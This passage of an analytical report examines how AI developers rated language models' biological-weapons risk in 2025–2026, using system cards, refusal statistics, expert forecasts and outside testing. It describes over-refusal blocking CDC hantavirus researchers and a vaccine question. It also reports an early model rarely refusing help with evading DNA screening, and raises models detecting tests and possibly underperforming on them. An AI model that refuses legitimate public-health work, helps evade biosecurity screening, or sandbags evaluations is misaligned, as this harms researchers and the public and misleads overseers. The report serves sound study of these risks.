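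OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder. Digital Trends reports that the later GPT-5.6 models have the High designation.

### The system cards of 2026

Anthropic made a stronger claim in June 2026, in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", whereas it had earlier described only what it couldn't rule out. The new claim is a judgement about $P_U - P_I$ for attackers who already have substantial resources, and it leaves open how much of that gain a jailbreak would recover from a guarded model.

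Anthropic nevertheless judged Mythos 5 to be below its threshold for novel weapons. By then it had separate thresholds for help with known and novel biological and chemical weapons. In September 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons. The June and September judgements may rest on slightly different standards, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the company's policy changes. In November, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* mentioned a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2.

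OpenAI's autumn system cards help show how refusals affect a model's rating. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a model for biology and drug development that only approved organisations may use. The model has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time, and no extra training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The two models differ in what they will answer and who may use them.

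On a test of knowledge related to biological risk, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. Refusals earned no credit, and Astra scored 63.3% while Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%. Both use the same underlying model, so Rosalind-6's lower refusal rate probably accounts for most of the 15-point gap. Testing a model with its safeguards on can therefore badly understate the knowledge that a jailbreak might make available.

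OpenAI corrects for refusals by also calculating a score that counts each one as a right answer, which gives Rosalind-6 85.0%. The company's indicative mark for High is 80%, so the model passes with the correction and falls just short without it. The correction presumably overstates the model's ability, since it would have got some of those questions wrong. With the correction, Rosalind-6 passed the High mark on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the rating. The company cautioned that the tests measure particular abilities, not a model's full capacity to cause biological harm.

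OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate tests for the High and Critical ratings in biology. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, as High. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out several tests that were new to him. One asked the model to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. In another, Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra run weeks of simulated laboratory work, in which it altered the DNA of three harmless organisms and had to recover from its own mistakes. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for concern on this simulation, so it is hard to see how the score could change the rating.

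OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous ideas with an unguarded version of GPT-6.2 Astra. They used short, open-ended requests, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. OpenAI published their overall verdict that the model showed "weakness" in this task and struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. It withheld the specific findings because they could draw attention to harmful ideas. The verdict supports a rating below Critical, but it has little bearing on help with a known weapon, which requires no new idea.

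| Model | Conclusion on biology | Evidence published | Withheld or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Could not rule out the need for Level 3 | Average scores of plans written with and without the model | Marking scheme and reasons for the limits |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | High, as a precaution | Test results and an account of outside testing | Whether a novice would really gain |
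| GPT-Rosalind-6 (October 2026) | High | Refusal rates, and scores with and without credit for refusals | How far the scores carry over to real harm |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | High | Test results and two experts' overall verdict | The experts' findings; a worrying level for the laboratory simulation |

### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, estimated the chance of an attack, which a rating doesn't give. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how their answers would change if language models gained certain abilities.

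The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if models had several hypothetical abilities, one of which was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Even if each epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the difference would amount to an expected

$$(0.015 - 0.003) \times 100{,}000 = 1{,}200$$

extra deaths a year.

The experts thought most of this increase was avoidable. Their median estimate fell to 0.4% for a world in which capable models stay on their developers' own systems, with safeguards against jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers must screen their orders, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That removes 1.1 of the 1.2 added percentage points. The 0.4% is for the measures combined, so it doesn't show what chatbot safeguards would achieve alone. It also excludes the case in which anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model. Screening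 has moved somewhat closer to what the experts imagined. By November 2026, the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

Most participants expected that models would not match the virologists until after 2030, but testing suggested that o3 had already done so in spring 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' answers then imply that the risk has already risen towards 1.5%. That inference is shaky because the experts assumed several abilities when they gave that figure, and people who imagine a model that good may also imagine other advances arriving with it. The estimate also depends on how much high test scores translate into practical help for beginners, and the forecasters in the Active Site trial overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory.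 Forecasters have therefore misjudged both the pace of progress on tests and its practical effect, and the 1.5% estimate relies on both.

Parry and colleagues report that respondents gave risk estimates in a notably narrower range after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. People who read the same evidence and compare answers tend to converge whether or not they are right. Later work may also widen the range again. SecureBio and RAND reviewed the trial's transcripts and found that models had frequently given incorrect advice. If bad advice, and not only inexperience, held participants back, more accurate models could still provide some of the help that the forecasters had expected.

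The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a cautious middle position. It says that models can provide expert-level laboratory instructions, and that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that models would meaningfully help novices. But it also says that it is difficult to judge how much material obstacles still hold attackers back, and it does not conclude that attacks have become more likely. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may choose ineffective measures if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof. The report came out in February 2026, before Anthropic's stronger statement about Mythos 5.

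### Whether to trust these judgements

Developers are judging their own products. A reassuring conclusion spares a company the expense of strict safeguards and complaints from customers whose questions get refused. An alarming one can make the model sound powerful and may encourage regulations that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. These incentives conflict, and an outsider can't tell which was stronger in a particular case.

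The best reply to the charge that high ratings are advertising is that they cost the company money, because the filters they bring turn away paying customers. This reply was more persuasive in 2025, when such ratings were new. OpenAI has since given the same High rating to models from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6.2 Astra, released 16 months apart, so another High rating is weak evidence of how much more dangerous a new model is. Developers' standards also differ. SpaceXAI placed Grok 4.6 below its own thresholds despite the model's very high virology score.

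*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* criticized research in this field in December 2024 as often speculative or limited in its methods and transparency. OpenAI's latest system cards contain many more figures, but outsiders still can't repeat the most sensitive tests. Developers answer that publishing the details could help an attacker. That is a good reason to withhold two experts' ideas about new pathogens, but a much weaker one for withholding how a company chose a threshold or what range of scores was possible.

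Outside testers can see some of what the public can't. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's precautionary rating of ChatGPT agent and its use of external testers, but left open whether the safeguards would prevent misuse. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio found mixed changes in biology compared with earlier models and no "distinct step change".

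SecureBio also found that, with OpenAI's separate classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of production safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness would have mattered mainly to someone whose jailbreak could get past the classifiers. SecureBio depended on OpenAI for access and had 18 days from receiving the model to deliver its final report.

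A company that publishes its scores can also correct them publicly. In October, OpenAI lowered one of GPT-6 Astra's SecureBio scores from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra had used web search on that test and the models in the comparison had not.

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, points out that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting tests than GPT-6 Astra, while results on the High-level biology tests fell slightly. He worries that models might score below their true ability, but says this is more a general concern than a reaction to these scores. He also doubts that the models have reached the Critical level in biology, but he isn't confident.

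Forecasters have no product to sell, but they have very few past events to learn from. A standard way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If 2028 passes without a large human-caused epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% gets $0.003^2 = 0.000009$ and a forecast of 1.5% gets $0.015^2 = 0.000225$. Both are very close to the perfect score of 0, so the year would barely help show which forecast was better.

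Defenders of forecasting can reply that forecasts on shorter-term questions can be checked. Superforecasters came closer than virologists to the outcome of the laboratory trial, which is a modest reason to give their views on related questions more weight, but it doesn't show that anyone can distinguish a probability of 0.3% from one of 1.5%. Governments and companies still have to decide how much to spend on safeguards, and a rough estimate that people can criticise is better than an unstated one.

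### The cost of refusing too much

Precaution can also do harm. Constantin, citing the Wall Street Journal, recounts that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about hantavirus during an outbreak. Neither this account nor the one in Digital Trends reports how much time the researchers lost or whether they turned to another model. The episode shows that over-refusal can affect people doing urgent public-health work, but not how much damage it did.

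At least one ordinary user met a similar obstacle. In May 2026, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, by pell, described asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The safety filter paused the chat and offered to continue it with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. This is one person's anecdote, so it doesn't show how often the filter stopped such questions.

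Anthropic deliberately accepted some of this drawback when it launched Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter, which it then worked on narrowing. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to hold the model back until its safeguards were much better, which would have delayed the benefits to everyone. The filter openly redirects users to a less powerful model, according to Fortune (2026), so legitimate users who trigger it get a weaker answer and know why.

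SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) measures how often models refuse too much or too little. Specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, which range from harmless biology to subjects that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict for everyone. Most models' behaviour hardly changed between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. Some of these prompts are close to riskier subjects, so the test probably overstates how often the model would refuse a typical biology student. SecureBio adds that a system card describes how safeguards performed at launch, which may be out of date a few months later.

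Companies are now trying to make safeguards hinder legitimate research less by giving approved scientists more access than the public gets. OpenAI requires organisations that want GPT-Rosalind-6 to show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use and control over who can log in. Qualified people must review the model's results before anyone uses them to inform an experiment. GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses requests to make biological weapons, and it refused more questions on the biological-risk test than the previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which refused 1.8%. Anthropic has set up a programme with the US government for Claude Mythos 5.1's advanced biology abilities.

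OpenAI's separate route for government bodies covers health preparedness, so an agency like the CDC could presumably qualify. A small laboratory may find it harder to meet the conditions. Approval also takes time, and researchers who apply after an outbreak begins may have to work with the ordinary filters until they are approved.
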